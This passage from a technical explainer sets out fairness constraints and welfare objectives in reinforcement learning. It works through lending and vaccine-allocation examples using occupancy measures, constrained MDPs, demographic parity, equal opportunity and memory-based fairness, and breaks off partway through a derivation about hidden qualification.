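# Fairness constraints and welfare objectives in reinforcement learning, and the policies they produce

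## Reinforcement learning and fairness measures in brief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Each action brings a reward, a number that the designers choose to represent success, and training adjusts the rule to maximise the total reward over time. The method suits problems where a decision now alters the options available later. Many of these problems concern people, such as deciding which applicants receive a loan or an interview, or who gets a vaccine first. The total reward does not show who gained and who lost, so a rule with a high total may still serve some people badly. Research on fairness in reinforcement learning either restricts which rules training can produce or changes the quantity that training maximises. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in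 Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues.

### A lender as a decision process

In a simple example, a lender decides each month which applicants from the same population get loans. Every applicant has a low or a high credit score. Half of low-score borrowers repay, and nine in ten high-score borrowers do. The lender earns 40 units from each repayment and loses 60 on each default. A borrower who repays has a high score the next month, a borrower who defaults has a low one, and a refused applicant keeps the old score. The numbers are invented. The design simplifies the lending model in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), and scores change as in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018).

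The *state* $s$ is the applicant's situation at the start of a month, here the score. The *action* $a$ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the lender's expected profit. Approving a low-score applicant brings $0.5 \times 40 - 0.5 \times 60 = -10$, approving a high-score applicant brings $0.9 \times 40 - 0.1 \times 60 = 30$, and refusal brings 0. The *transition* $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the applicant is in state $s'$ next month. Together, these form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Deng and colleagues also include in the state a qualification $y$, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and which the lender cannot see when it decides. In the simple example, the chance of repayment depends only on the score, so the state needs only the score.

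A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may differ from month to month. An *episode* is a run of $H$ steps before the process restarts. Here it lasts two months. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode. When a process has no fixed end, researchers usually multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

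Suppose that in the first month the lender approves every high-score applicant and, by lot, one low-score applicant in five. In the second month it approves high scores only. The *value* $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the expected return from step $h$ onward for someone in state $s$ under this policy. The state-action value $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the lender takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it:

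$$A^\pi_h(s,a) = Q^\pi_h(s,a) - V^\pi_h(s).$$

Approving a low-score applicant in the first month loses 10 immediately but gives a 50% chance of a high-score customer worth 30 in the second month, so $Q = -10 + 0.5 \times 30 = 5$. Refusal gives $Q = 0$. The policy approves with probability 0.2, so $V = 1$, and the advantages are $+4$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. A lender that considered only the first month's return would refuse this applicant.

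### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action at each step:

$$q^\pi_h(s,a) = \Pr{}_\pi(s_h = s,\ a_h = a).$$

Suppose 60% of applicants start with low scores and 40% with high ones. In the first month, the lender's policy has an occupancy of 0.12 for low-score approvals, 0.48 for low-score refusals and 0.40 for high-score approvals. The high-score share in the second month is $0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.40 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. The lender approves everyone with a high score that month and refuses the other 58%.

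The return is linear in these numbers. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the short proof, here with rewards in place of their costs. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected reward at one step is each pair's reward times the probability of that pair. Hence

$$V^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} q^\pi_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

For the lender this gives $0.12 \times (-10) + 0.40 \times 30 + 0.42 \times 30 = 23.4$ units per applicant.

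The return is not linear in the policy's own probabilities. If the lender approves low-score applicants with probability $x$ in the first month and high-score applicants with probability $z$ in the second, the second month's profit is $30z(0.36 + 0.3x)$, which contains the product $xz$. Working with $q$ removes such products, and the price is a set of bookkeeping conditions. No entry may be negative. The first month's entries must match the starting population. After that, the share of people in each state must equal the share that the previous month's entries and the transition probabilities send there:

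$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

All of these conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding result for discounted problems. A lender who knows the transitions and rewards can therefore find the best policy by maximising a linear function over this polytope. This is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve quickly. The lender then recovers the policy from the solution by division, $\pi_h(a \mid s) = q_h(s,a) / \sum_b q_h(s,b)$.

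### Constraints and their price

A *constrained decision process* adds a second quantity $d(s,a)$, which also accumulates over the episode, and a limit $\alpha$ on its expected total. The task becomes

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(d) \le \alpha.$$

The total of $d$ is linear in $q$ for the same reason the return is, so the limit adds only one constraint to the linear program.

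Let $d$ count expected defaults. With no limit on $d$, the lender's best policy is to approve everyone in the first month, which returns 25.8 units per applicant and produces 40.6 defaults per 100 applicants over the two months. Refusing all low-score applicants returns 22.8 units with 7.6 defaults. If a supervisor caps defaults at 14.2 per 100, the best policy is the lottery described above, which approves one low-score applicant in five. Efroni and colleagues stress that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Under such a policy, two applicants with identical scores can get different answers by chance.

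The usual way of solving a decision process, which works backward from the last step and picks the best action in each state, also does not work under constraints. Under the cap, whether a given loan is acceptable depends on how many defaults the lender expects from its other borrowers.

The *Lagrangian* restores an unconstrained problem by charging for the constrained quantity. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a price per unit:

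$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi(r) - \lambda\,\bigl(V^\pi(d) - \alpha\bigr).$$

Approving one more low-score applicant in the first month adds 5 units of return and 0.55 expected defaults, 0.5 immediately and 0.05 in the second month. If the penalty per default is below $5/0.55 \approx 9.1$ units of return, the lender gains by approving all such applicants, and if it is higher, the lender gains by refusing them all. At exactly $5/0.55$, the lender is indifferent to how many it approves, and the one-in-five lottery just meets the cap.

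Algorithms search for the right Lagrange multiplier because it isn't known in advance. Efroni and colleagues describe the search as a game between two players. One picks the policy that maximises $L$ at the current multiplier, and the other raises the multiplier when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. The value of this game equals the best return available under the constraint.

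A linear program needs a variable for every combination of state, action and step, which becomes unmanageable once the state holds dozens of facts about each applicant. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network as the policy and improves it from sampled episodes. The usual method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used algorithms, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, list three fairness studies that adapted it. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of decisions and uses a learned estimate of $V$ to compute an advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ for each. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of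 actions with positive advantage and lowering the probability of the others. Repeated passes over the same data can change the policy so much that it performs worse, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of each action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of $\min\bigl(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)$, where "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the lender's approval probability of 0.20 for low scores could rise to 0.24 in one update before further increases stopped raising the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82, and the same objective with no limit on the policy change averaged −0.39.

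### Two measures of equal treatment between groups

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. For groups 1 and 2 at step $h$,

$$\Pr(a_h = 1 \mid g = 1) = \Pr(a_h = 1 \mid g = 2).$$

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares only people who are qualified:

$$\Pr(a_h = 1 \mid g = 1,\ y_h = 1) = \Pr(a_h = 1 \mid g = 2,\ y_h = 1).$$

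The original definitions have no time index, but Deng and colleagues impose them at every step. Most algorithms allow a small gap between the two sides of each equality. A hypothetical month of decisions shows how the measures differ.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and approved | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and approved | 2 | 6 |
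| Approval rate, all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Approval rate, qualified applicants | 80% | 80% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To close that gap by lending more to group 2, it would have to approve 20 more of that group's applicants. Only six of those remaining are qualified, so at least 14 of the new loans would go to people who will not repay.

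Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, which the same table can illustrate. First, it forbids a lender with perfect foresight from approving exactly the 60 and the 30 who will repay, though this policy satisfies equal opportunity. Second, it allows a lender to approve 50 good borrowers from group 1 and 50 people chosen at random from group 2, which can happen when the lender has little data on group 2. Equal opportunity is difficult to apply in practice because it depends on $y$, and a lender sees whether someone repays only after granting the loan. This problem is known as selective labels. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a zero gap among approved applicants does not guarantee a zero gap in the whole population.

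A rule that equalises treatment in a single round may fail later because loans change the people who apply next. If a group receives more loans but defaults on many of them, its scores fall, and Liu and colleagues showed that either measure can cause such a decline. Conversely, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies conditions under which a policy that gives fairness more weight looks costlier to the lender on present data but turns out better for the lender too, once it has affected the population.

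### Groups and stakeholders

Demographic parity and equal opportunity assess whether one decision maker, such as a lender, treats groups alike. The lender's only objective is profit, and statistics about the groups limit how it may pursue that objective.

A separate line of work considers several stakeholders, each with its own reward function, who are all affected by one policy. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) gives the example of vaccine distribution, where vulnerable people have a more urgent need than others. With $n$ stakeholders and reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$, a policy $\pi$ produces $n$ returns $V^\pi(r_1), \dots, V^\pi(r_n)$, all computed from the same occupancy measure. The main ways to combine these returns into one number to maximise are minimum welfare, generalized Gini welfare and Nash welfare. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane,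 Saxena and colleagues, 2022) divides the field similarly, but by purpose, into work that aims to reduce bias against demographic groups and work that aims to share out a resource such as network capacity.

A policy can satisfy a fairness constraint and still benefit one group while harming another. Suppose a lender approves half of each group, and most borrowers in the first group repay while most in the second default. Demographic parity holds exactly because the approval rates are equal. But if each group is a stakeholder whose reward is the change in its members' credit scores, the first group's reward is positive and the second's is negative.

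## Deciding what must be equal, for whom and over what period

Whether a policy counts as fair depends on what its designers set out to equalise, for whom, and over what period. Reuel and Ma found that researchers use highly inconsistent definitions of fairness, some of them mutually exclusive. Researchers often pick one without much justification, because nobody has worked out a structured way to match a definition to an application.

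### The quantity to equalise

Decisions are the easiest quantity to compare. Checking demographic parity, for instance, takes only a record of applications and approvals. The law also often governs decisions. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, give the US ban on employment discrimination as an example. But equal decisions can do lasting damage if the decision maker chooses carelessly. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, describe a firm that hires under-qualified women to equalise hiring rates. The women's results on the job could later serve as an excuse for hiring more men.

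Accuracy matters more where mistakes cause most of the harm. Cimpean and colleagues study a program that flags card payments for a fraud check, which inconveniences genuine customers. Suppose it flags 10 payments in each of two groups, and 8 of those are fraudulent in the first group but only 2 in the second. The flagging rates are equal, but 2 genuine customers are inconvenienced in the first group and 8 in the second. Comparing the share of correct decisions may also miss this difference, because it counts a missed fraud and a false alarm the same way. A stricter rule, *equalised odds*, compares each kind of error separately.

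Returns count benefits and losses that a record of decisions leaves out. If each group has a reward function, such as the change in its members' savings, designers can require the groups' expected returns to be close. The value of this comparison depends on how well the reward functions measure those benefits and losses. Two groups can also collect the same total reward over an episode even if one is gaining at the end and the other is losing.

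For this reason some researchers compare people's later state. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, limit the gap between two groups' mean scores after the decisions have taken effect. If group $g$ starts with mean score $\mu_g$, a share $D_g(x)$ of its members has score $x$, and the policy selects them with probability $\pi_g(x)$, the new mean is

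$$\mu'_g = \mu_g + \sum_x \pi_g(x)\,D_g(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x)],$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the change in score that follows selection. The policy is fair if $|\mu'_A - \mu'_B| \le \alpha$.

This rule can require a lender to make loans that lose money. Suppose a repayment earns the lender 40 units and adds 50 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the lender 60 units and removes 50 points. Lending to an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying then loses 5 units on average and raises the applicant's score by an average of 5 points. Jabbari and Wang call such people investment candidates. A lender that maximises one round's profit refuses them all, but a limit on the gap between the groups' mean scores may require it to lend to those in the lower-scoring group. The lender could also narrow the gap by lending to people in the higher-scoring group who will probably default, which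 would lower that group's mean score, so a gap rule needs some protection against this kind of levelling down.

How much utility such a rule sacrifices depends heavily on the period. Jabbari and Wang measure the loss by the price of fairness, the share of the best attainable utility lost to the constraint. They prove that in a single round, a strict limit can eliminate almost all of the lender's profit even when the two groups start with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores have a low price of fairness. A designer who tested the rule on one round would probably reject it because of the lost profit.

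Two groups with the same mean score can still have very different outcomes. If everyone in one group scores 600, and half of the other scores 500 and half 700, both means are 600, but a lender with a cut-off of 650 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. Hu and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 100 points. They also expect equal distributions to make it easier to satisfy several fairness rules for decisions at once. If two groups have the same mix of scores and repayment chances, any policy that ignores group membership satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

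Researchers have proposed other quantities that concern people's prospects. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) compares the average gain in qualification that members of each group can expect. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys measures of effort, such as the average distance from approval among each group's refused applicants. A few people very far from the cut-off can distort that average, so an alternative is to compare the share of each group's refused applicants who could reach approval with a fixed amount of effort.

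### The people to compare

Most of these rules require choosing which groups to compare. Cimpean and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so that a rule can cover women, foreign applicants, and foreign women. They also record group membership again at each step, because an applicant may be older when reapplying and a bank customer may pay from another continent while travelling.

A group rule uses only the attributes that define the groups, so it cannot reveal when two similar members of the same group are treated differently. A rule about individuals cannot guarantee equal treatment between groups. Cimpean and colleagues found in their hiring and fraud simulations that a policy could do well on one kind of rule but not the other. Jabbari and colleagues compare actions instead of people, and forbid a learner to favour an action over one with a higher long-term reward.

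A system may also affect the same fixed set of stakeholders repeatedly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) examines which stakeholders a system disregards over a long period. In its example, an AI system repeatedly leaves out a university when users ask for recommendations, even though the university offers suitable courses. One omission may mean little, since no list can include everyone, so the problem is visible only across the sequence of recommendations.

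### Equal rates at every step, unequal totals

Designers can compare groups at each step, add up the gaps over an episode, pool the counts from all steps into one rate per group, or look only at the state people reach at the end. Adding up gaps and pooling counts can lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a bank that aims for demographic parity between blue and red applicants over two steps. In the last column of the table, the bank's one red approval comes at step one instead of step two.

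| Approvals | Blue | Red | Red, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Step two | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Both steps | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 | 1 of 101 |

In the original case, both groups have an approval rate of 0% at step one and 100% at step two. Every per-step gap is zero, and so is any sum of those gaps. Yet over both steps the bank has approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones.

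After the move, the gap is one percentage point at step one and 100 points at step two. The sum of squared gaps rises from 0 to 1.0001, even though the bank still approves one red applicant out of 101 in total. A bank that minimises summed gaps would therefore rather approve the only red applicant at step two than any of the hundred at step one. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination within a group.

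The difference comes from the weights. Let $S_{g,h}$ be the number of approvals for group $g$ at step $h$, and $D_{g,h}$ the number of applicants. The ratio of totals is a weighted average of the per-step rates:

$$\frac{\sum_h S_{g,h}}{\sum_h D_{g,h}} = \sum_h \frac{D_{g,h}}{\sum_k D_{g,k}} \cdot \frac{S_{g,h}}{D_{g,h}}.$$

Each step counts in proportion to its number of applicants, so each person counts equally. A plain average would give each step the same weight, so one of a hundred applicants at a step would count for a hundredth as much as someone who applies alone. It would also give both groups an approval rate of 50%.

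The example does not settle which measure is right. The bank was equally strict with everyone at step one and equally generous with everyone at step two, and the totals differ because most red applicants applied at step one. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. If the bank became strict because red applicants were arriving, the per-step rates miss discrimination that shows up in the totals. If the bank had run short of funds that month, the gap comes from unlucky timing, but the red applicants are just as badly off.

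Xu and colleagues extend the ratio of totals to other rules by changing what they count in the numerator, which they call supply, and the denominator, which they call demand. For equal opportunity, supply is the number of qualified people approved and demand is the number of qualified people. In a vaccination problem, supply is the number of vaccinations a group receives and demand is its number of new infections. Their formal definition discounts later steps, so the date of an approval can still affect the ratio slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the red group's rate is 0.89% in the original case and 0.99% after the move. The ratio also requires its own training method because it is not a plain sum over steps.

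Xu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring equal ratios does not constrain demand itself. A lender whose decisions reduce the number of qualified people in a group from 30 to 5 can approve 4 of those 5 and still match another group's 80% approval rate. Two groups can also receive the same number of vaccinations per infection while one has far more infections. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a separate term to the objective to keep demand within bounds.

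A measure can also cover a period between one step and the whole episode. Cimpean and colleagues compute rates over a window of past decisions, and the designer chooses its length. With a short window, the rates change soon after treatment changes, but they may be based on few people.

### The case for a rule at every step

Pooling the counts allows later decisions to offset earlier ones, even when different people are involved. Suppose 100 new people from each of two groups apply each month. In the first month a lender approves 50 from group 1 and 10 from group 2, and in the second month 50 and 90. Each group ends with 100 approvals out of 200. But the people from group 2 who applied in the first month gain nothing from the second month's approvals. In the second month, applicants from group 1 have much worse odds than those from group 2 because the lender is offsetting decisions made before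 they applied.

A per-step rule prevents both problems. It protects the members of each cohort when they apply, and it leaves no imbalance between groups to correct in later steps. It also suits a legal duty that applies to every decision. Hu and colleagues therefore define short-term fairness as equal outcomes or equal performance for the cohort taking part in a given period, and they want it to hold throughout training and afterwards.

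A lender can follow such a rule and still plan for the long term. Deng and colleagues impose it at each step while the lender maximises its reward over the whole episode. They have seasonal activities in mind, such as mortgage lending, which is busiest in spring and summer, or graduate admissions, which run from autumn to about December. The lender can pick the policy with the best long-term result from all those that treat each month's applicants alike.

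The lending model of Liu and colleagues showed that a per-step rule cannot guarantee fairness over the full period. Hu and colleagues give the example of a bank that sets different cut-offs for two groups to equalise approvals, which may not bring their credit scores any closer together. Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the lender's reward and the groups' well-being, and do not claim that their constraints solve it. Gohar and colleagues conclude that the tension between fairness at each step and over the whole run needs more study.

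### Fairness that depends on history

Making up for earlier unequal treatment makes more sense when the same stakeholders are present at every step. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccines to countries A and B over four months. The first sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. The second sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but the first leaves B without any protection for two months.

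To tell the plans apart, Alamdari and colleagues define a status vector $U(\tau_t)$, which records how well each stakeholder has done in the history $\tau_t$ up to step $t$. A fairness score then combines the status vectors from chosen times:

$$W_{\mathrm{ex}}\bigl(U(\tau_{t_1}), U(\tau_{t_2}), \dots, U(\tau_{t_k})\bigr).$$

There are four versions, depending on when the gap is checked. The table applies each version to the vaccine plans. Each score is the sum, over all checks, of the gap in doses received so far, so a lower score is fairer.

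| Version | When to check | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | At fixed intervals, here every two months | 40,000 | 0 |
| Anytime | After every step, here every month | 80,000 | 0 |
| Bounded | When a condition holds, here at 60,000 and 80,000 doses delivered | 20,000 | 0 |

Anytime fairness is checked at every step, but unlike a per-step constraint, it is measured over all the steps so far, so a country that fell behind in January is entitled to catch up in February.

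Designers must also decide whether a later disadvantage can cancel an earlier advantage. Suppose the monthly shipments go to A, B, B and A, in that order. Country A is 10,000 doses above the two countries' average after the first month and 10,000 below it after the third. The countries are level after the second and fourth months. If the score adds up the absolute gaps, both gaps count as unfairness. If it first adds up each country's own surpluses and shortfalls, the total is zero for both countries. Alamdari and colleagues allow either approach.

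### Giving the policy a memory

A policy based only on the present situation can fail all four versions. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of handing out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children who eat them immediately. If all three children are always waiting, every step looks the same, so a policy without memory can only choose the same child every time or draw lots with fixed odds. Even with equal odds, the chance that each child gets exactly eight is only about 3.4%. Adding a clock would solve this simple case, because the policy could rotate among the children, but not the case where children are sometimes absent.

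Designers can fix this by adding a memory $m$ to the state. After each action, a fixed rule updates it, $m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, m)$. For the doughnuts, $m$ can hold the number each child has received. The status vector then depends only on the enlarged state, so standard training methods can use a fairness score computed from that vector as an ordinary reward. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status vector has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track its current value. An unbounded running total fails this condition, though a total is manageable when episodes are short.

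A larger state takes longer to learn because the same situation appears with many different histories. The FairQCM algorithm learns more from each experience. When a server gives a customer a doughnut, the algorithm works out what the new memory and reward would have been if the earlier counts had been different, and learns from these invented cases too.

Alamdari and colleagues tested it in two small simulations, with ten runs of each method. In the first, a shop makes one doughnut at each of 100 steps for five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. The reward is a form of Nash welfare computed from the doughnuts received so far, and a doughnut given to an absent customer earns no reward. In the second, a bank makes loans over 40 steps to four people, two from each group, with starting credit scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The reward falls as the gap between the groups' loan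 totals grows, and it includes a large penalty if the bank's profit margin ends below 10%. FairQCM achieved the best fairness scores in both simulations, and every method in the lending test reached the profit target. A recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past, beat some of the hand-designed memories. Every learner had some form of memory, so the results show which kinds train well but don't measure how much memory itself contributes.

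Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, did include a learner without memory. They also question whether a policy should remember everything. In their example, Alice takes part alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If one item of equal value to both arrives at each step, a policy that equalises totals gives Bob the next ten, although Alice took nothing from Bob. Kumar and Yeoh propose to let old benefits fade:

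$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

where $u_i^t$ is what person $i$ receives at step $t$ and $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma_p = 0$ the policy ignores the past, and at $\gamma_p = 1$ it remembers everything. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, a benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and Bob gets the next five items instead of ten.

Fading also limits how large the remembered totals can grow. If nobody can receive more than 1 unit per step, a full total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, whereas with $\gamma_p = 0.99$ the remembered total never exceeds 100. Kumar and Yeoh tested the effect with PPO on a task that hands out two items per step among ten people, two of whom always have high needs. They trained each version ten times for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. The learner without memory produced high inequality at every episode length. Full memory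 worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. Policies with fading memory stayed fair at all lengths.

The best fading factor $\gamma_p$ depended on the objective. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but minimum welfare needed 0.99, because its reward changes only when the worst-off person's position does. The proof about memory size explains the failure of full memory only indirectly, because it counts cells in a grid and PPO uses a neural network. Choosing $\gamma_p$ is also a moral decision, since it determines how long a past disadvantage continues to count.

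### Matching the requirement to the setting

Much depends on whether new people arrive at each step or the same ones return, and on what the decision maker can observe.

| Requirement | Setting it suits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates at every step | New people apply each time, and qualification is hard to observe | Hiring rounds | Careless selection to meet the target |
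| Equal approval rates among the qualified at every step | New people apply each time, and records show who succeeds | Graduate admissions | No outcomes for people the policy rejected |
| Equal error rates | Mistakes cause most of the harm | Fraud checks | Unflagged cases remain unverified |
| Equal ratios of totals | The same groups need a service throughout, in varying numbers | Vaccinations per new infection | Later service can mask early neglect |
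| Similar group returns | Benefits add up and share a common unit | Changes in savings | Equal totals can hide a decline |
| Similar later states | Decisions alter people's prospects, and the decision maker can invest over many rounds | Lending that changes credit scores | High short-term cost, or levelling down |
| Periodic, anytime or bounded fairness | The same stakeholders return, and delay harms them | Vaccine shipments to countries | The policy needs a memory, which slows training |
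| Fairness with a fading memory | The process runs for a long time, and newcomers join | Continuing allocation of aid | Old disadvantages stop counting |

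## Writing and solving a fairness constraint at every step

Deng and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns from data how to maximise total reward while meeting a fairness constraint at every step, for problems small enough to list every state. The constraint is simple, but the problem is difficult, mostly because the lender cannot see who is qualified.

### The constrained problem

In their model, a share $w_1$ of the population belongs to group 1 and a share $w_2$ to group 2. At step $h$ each person has a visible feature $x_h$, such as a credit score, and a hidden qualification $y_h$. The lender decides with a separate policy for each group, $\pi^g_h(a \mid x)$. The person's score and qualification then change with probabilities $p^g(x',y' \mid x,y,a)$, which may also differ between groups. Under demographic parity, the lender's problem is

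$$\max_{\pi^1,\pi^2}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{g} w_g\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^g}\bigl[r^g(x_h,y_h,a_h)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr{}_{\pi^1}(a_h=1)=\Pr{}_{\pi^2}(a_h=1)\ \text{ for every } h.$$

Equal opportunity restricts both probabilities to people with $y_h = 1$. The constraint prevents the lender from solving a separate problem for each group, because a decision about group 1 in the first month can affect what the lender should do with group 2 in the last month.

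Valdrighi and colleagues use the same form but allow a gap of up to a fixed tolerance $\omega$ at each step. Both versions limit probabilities, so the observed rates still vary by chance. If a policy approves each of 100 applicants per group with probability one half, a difference of 7 percentage points between the groups would not be unusual.

The lender must use group membership to apply a separate policy to each group. Deng and colleagues note that their technique also works with one policy for both groups, which a lender would need if it is not allowed to use group membership.

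### A two-step example

Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are qualified. For now, the lender can see who is qualified. It earns 1 for accepting a qualified person and loses 1 for accepting an unqualified one. Half of the unqualified people it accepts become qualified by the second step, and nobody else changes.

With no constraint, the lender accepts exactly the qualified people at both steps and earns $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$ per person at each. Accepting an unqualified person at the first step would lose 1 immediately for an expected later gain of only 0.5.

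Demographic parity requires the lender to accept both groups at the same rate $c$. If $c$ is between 40% and 60%, the lender can accept only qualified people from group 1 and earn $c$ per group member. In group 2, it accepts all of the qualified 40% and then unqualified people until it reaches $c$, so it earns $0.4 - (c - 0.4) = 0.8 - c$ per group member. The average across the two groups is 0.4 for every such $c$, so a lender that considers only the first step is indifferent between these rates.

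The second step breaks the tie. Group 2's qualified share becomes $0.4 + (c - 0.4)/2$. The best reward under parity at that step equals this share, because group 2 still has fewer qualified members than group 1.

| Rule and first-step choice | First reward | Group 2 qualified at step two | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.50 | 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Demographic parity, 40% accepted | 0.40 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
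| Demographic parity, 50% accepted | 0.40 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Demographic parity, 60% accepted | 0.40 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.50 | 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The best policy under parity accepts 60% of each group at the first step. Its price of fairness is 10%, compared with 20% for a lender that breaks the tie at 40%. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), whose model Deng and colleagues build on, contains a related proof that a lender that picks the best fair policy at each step can earn less over the long run than it would under another policy.

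Equal opportunity costs the lender nothing here, because the unconstrained policy already satisfies it by accepting every qualified person in both groups. Equal opportunity also leaves the 20-point difference in qualification unchanged, while parity at 60% halves it. This advantage of parity depends on the assumption that people who are accepted and then fail are not harmed. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, however, defaults lower borrowers' scores.

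### The constraint as an occupancy measure

Let $q^g_h(x,y,a)$ be the probability that a member of group $g$ has feature $x$ and qualification $y$ and receives decision $a$ at step $h$. As with a single group, the total reward and the bookkeeping conditions are linear in these numbers. A group's approval rate is a sum of entries, so demographic parity with tolerance $c_h$ becomes

$$-c_h \ \le\ \sum_{x,y} q^1_h(x,y,1) - \sum_{x,y} q^2_h(x,y,1)\ \le\ c_h.$$

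These are two linear inequalities per step. If the lender can see qualification, as in the example, the whole problem remains a linear program.

Like the cap on defaults, a fairness constraint can require lotteries, as *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out. In the example, the lender accepts 60% of group 2 by taking all of its qualified members and a third of its unqualified members. If the lender cannot tell the unqualified members apart, it has to choose among them by lot.

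Equal opportunity is less convenient because it compares ratios:

$$\frac{\sum_x q^1_h(x,1,1)}{\sum_{x,a} q^1_h(x,1,a)} = \frac{\sum_x q^2_h(x,1,1)}{\sum_{x,a} q^2_h(x,1,a)}.$$

The denominators are the shares of each group that are qualified. They are known at the first step but depend on earlier decisions after that, so clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, even when the lender can see who is qualified. The lender could avoid these products by fixing the common rate for each step in advance, since each numerator would then be a known multiple of its denominator, but it would still have to search for the best set of rates.

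### Why hidden qualification makes the problem hard

When the lender cannot see qualification, it must treat qualified and unqualified people with the same feature alike. A linear program would ignore this restriction and approve only the people who will repay. Deng and colleagues therefore require equal approval probabilities for both kinds of people at every value of $x$:

$$\frac{q_h(x,1,1)}{q_h(x,1,0)+q_h(x,1,1)} = \frac{q_h(x,0,1)}{q_h(x,0,0)+q_h(x,0,1)}.$$

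Multiplying out gives

$$q_h(x,1,1)\,q_h(x,0,0) = q_h(x,1,0)\,q_h(x,0,1).$$

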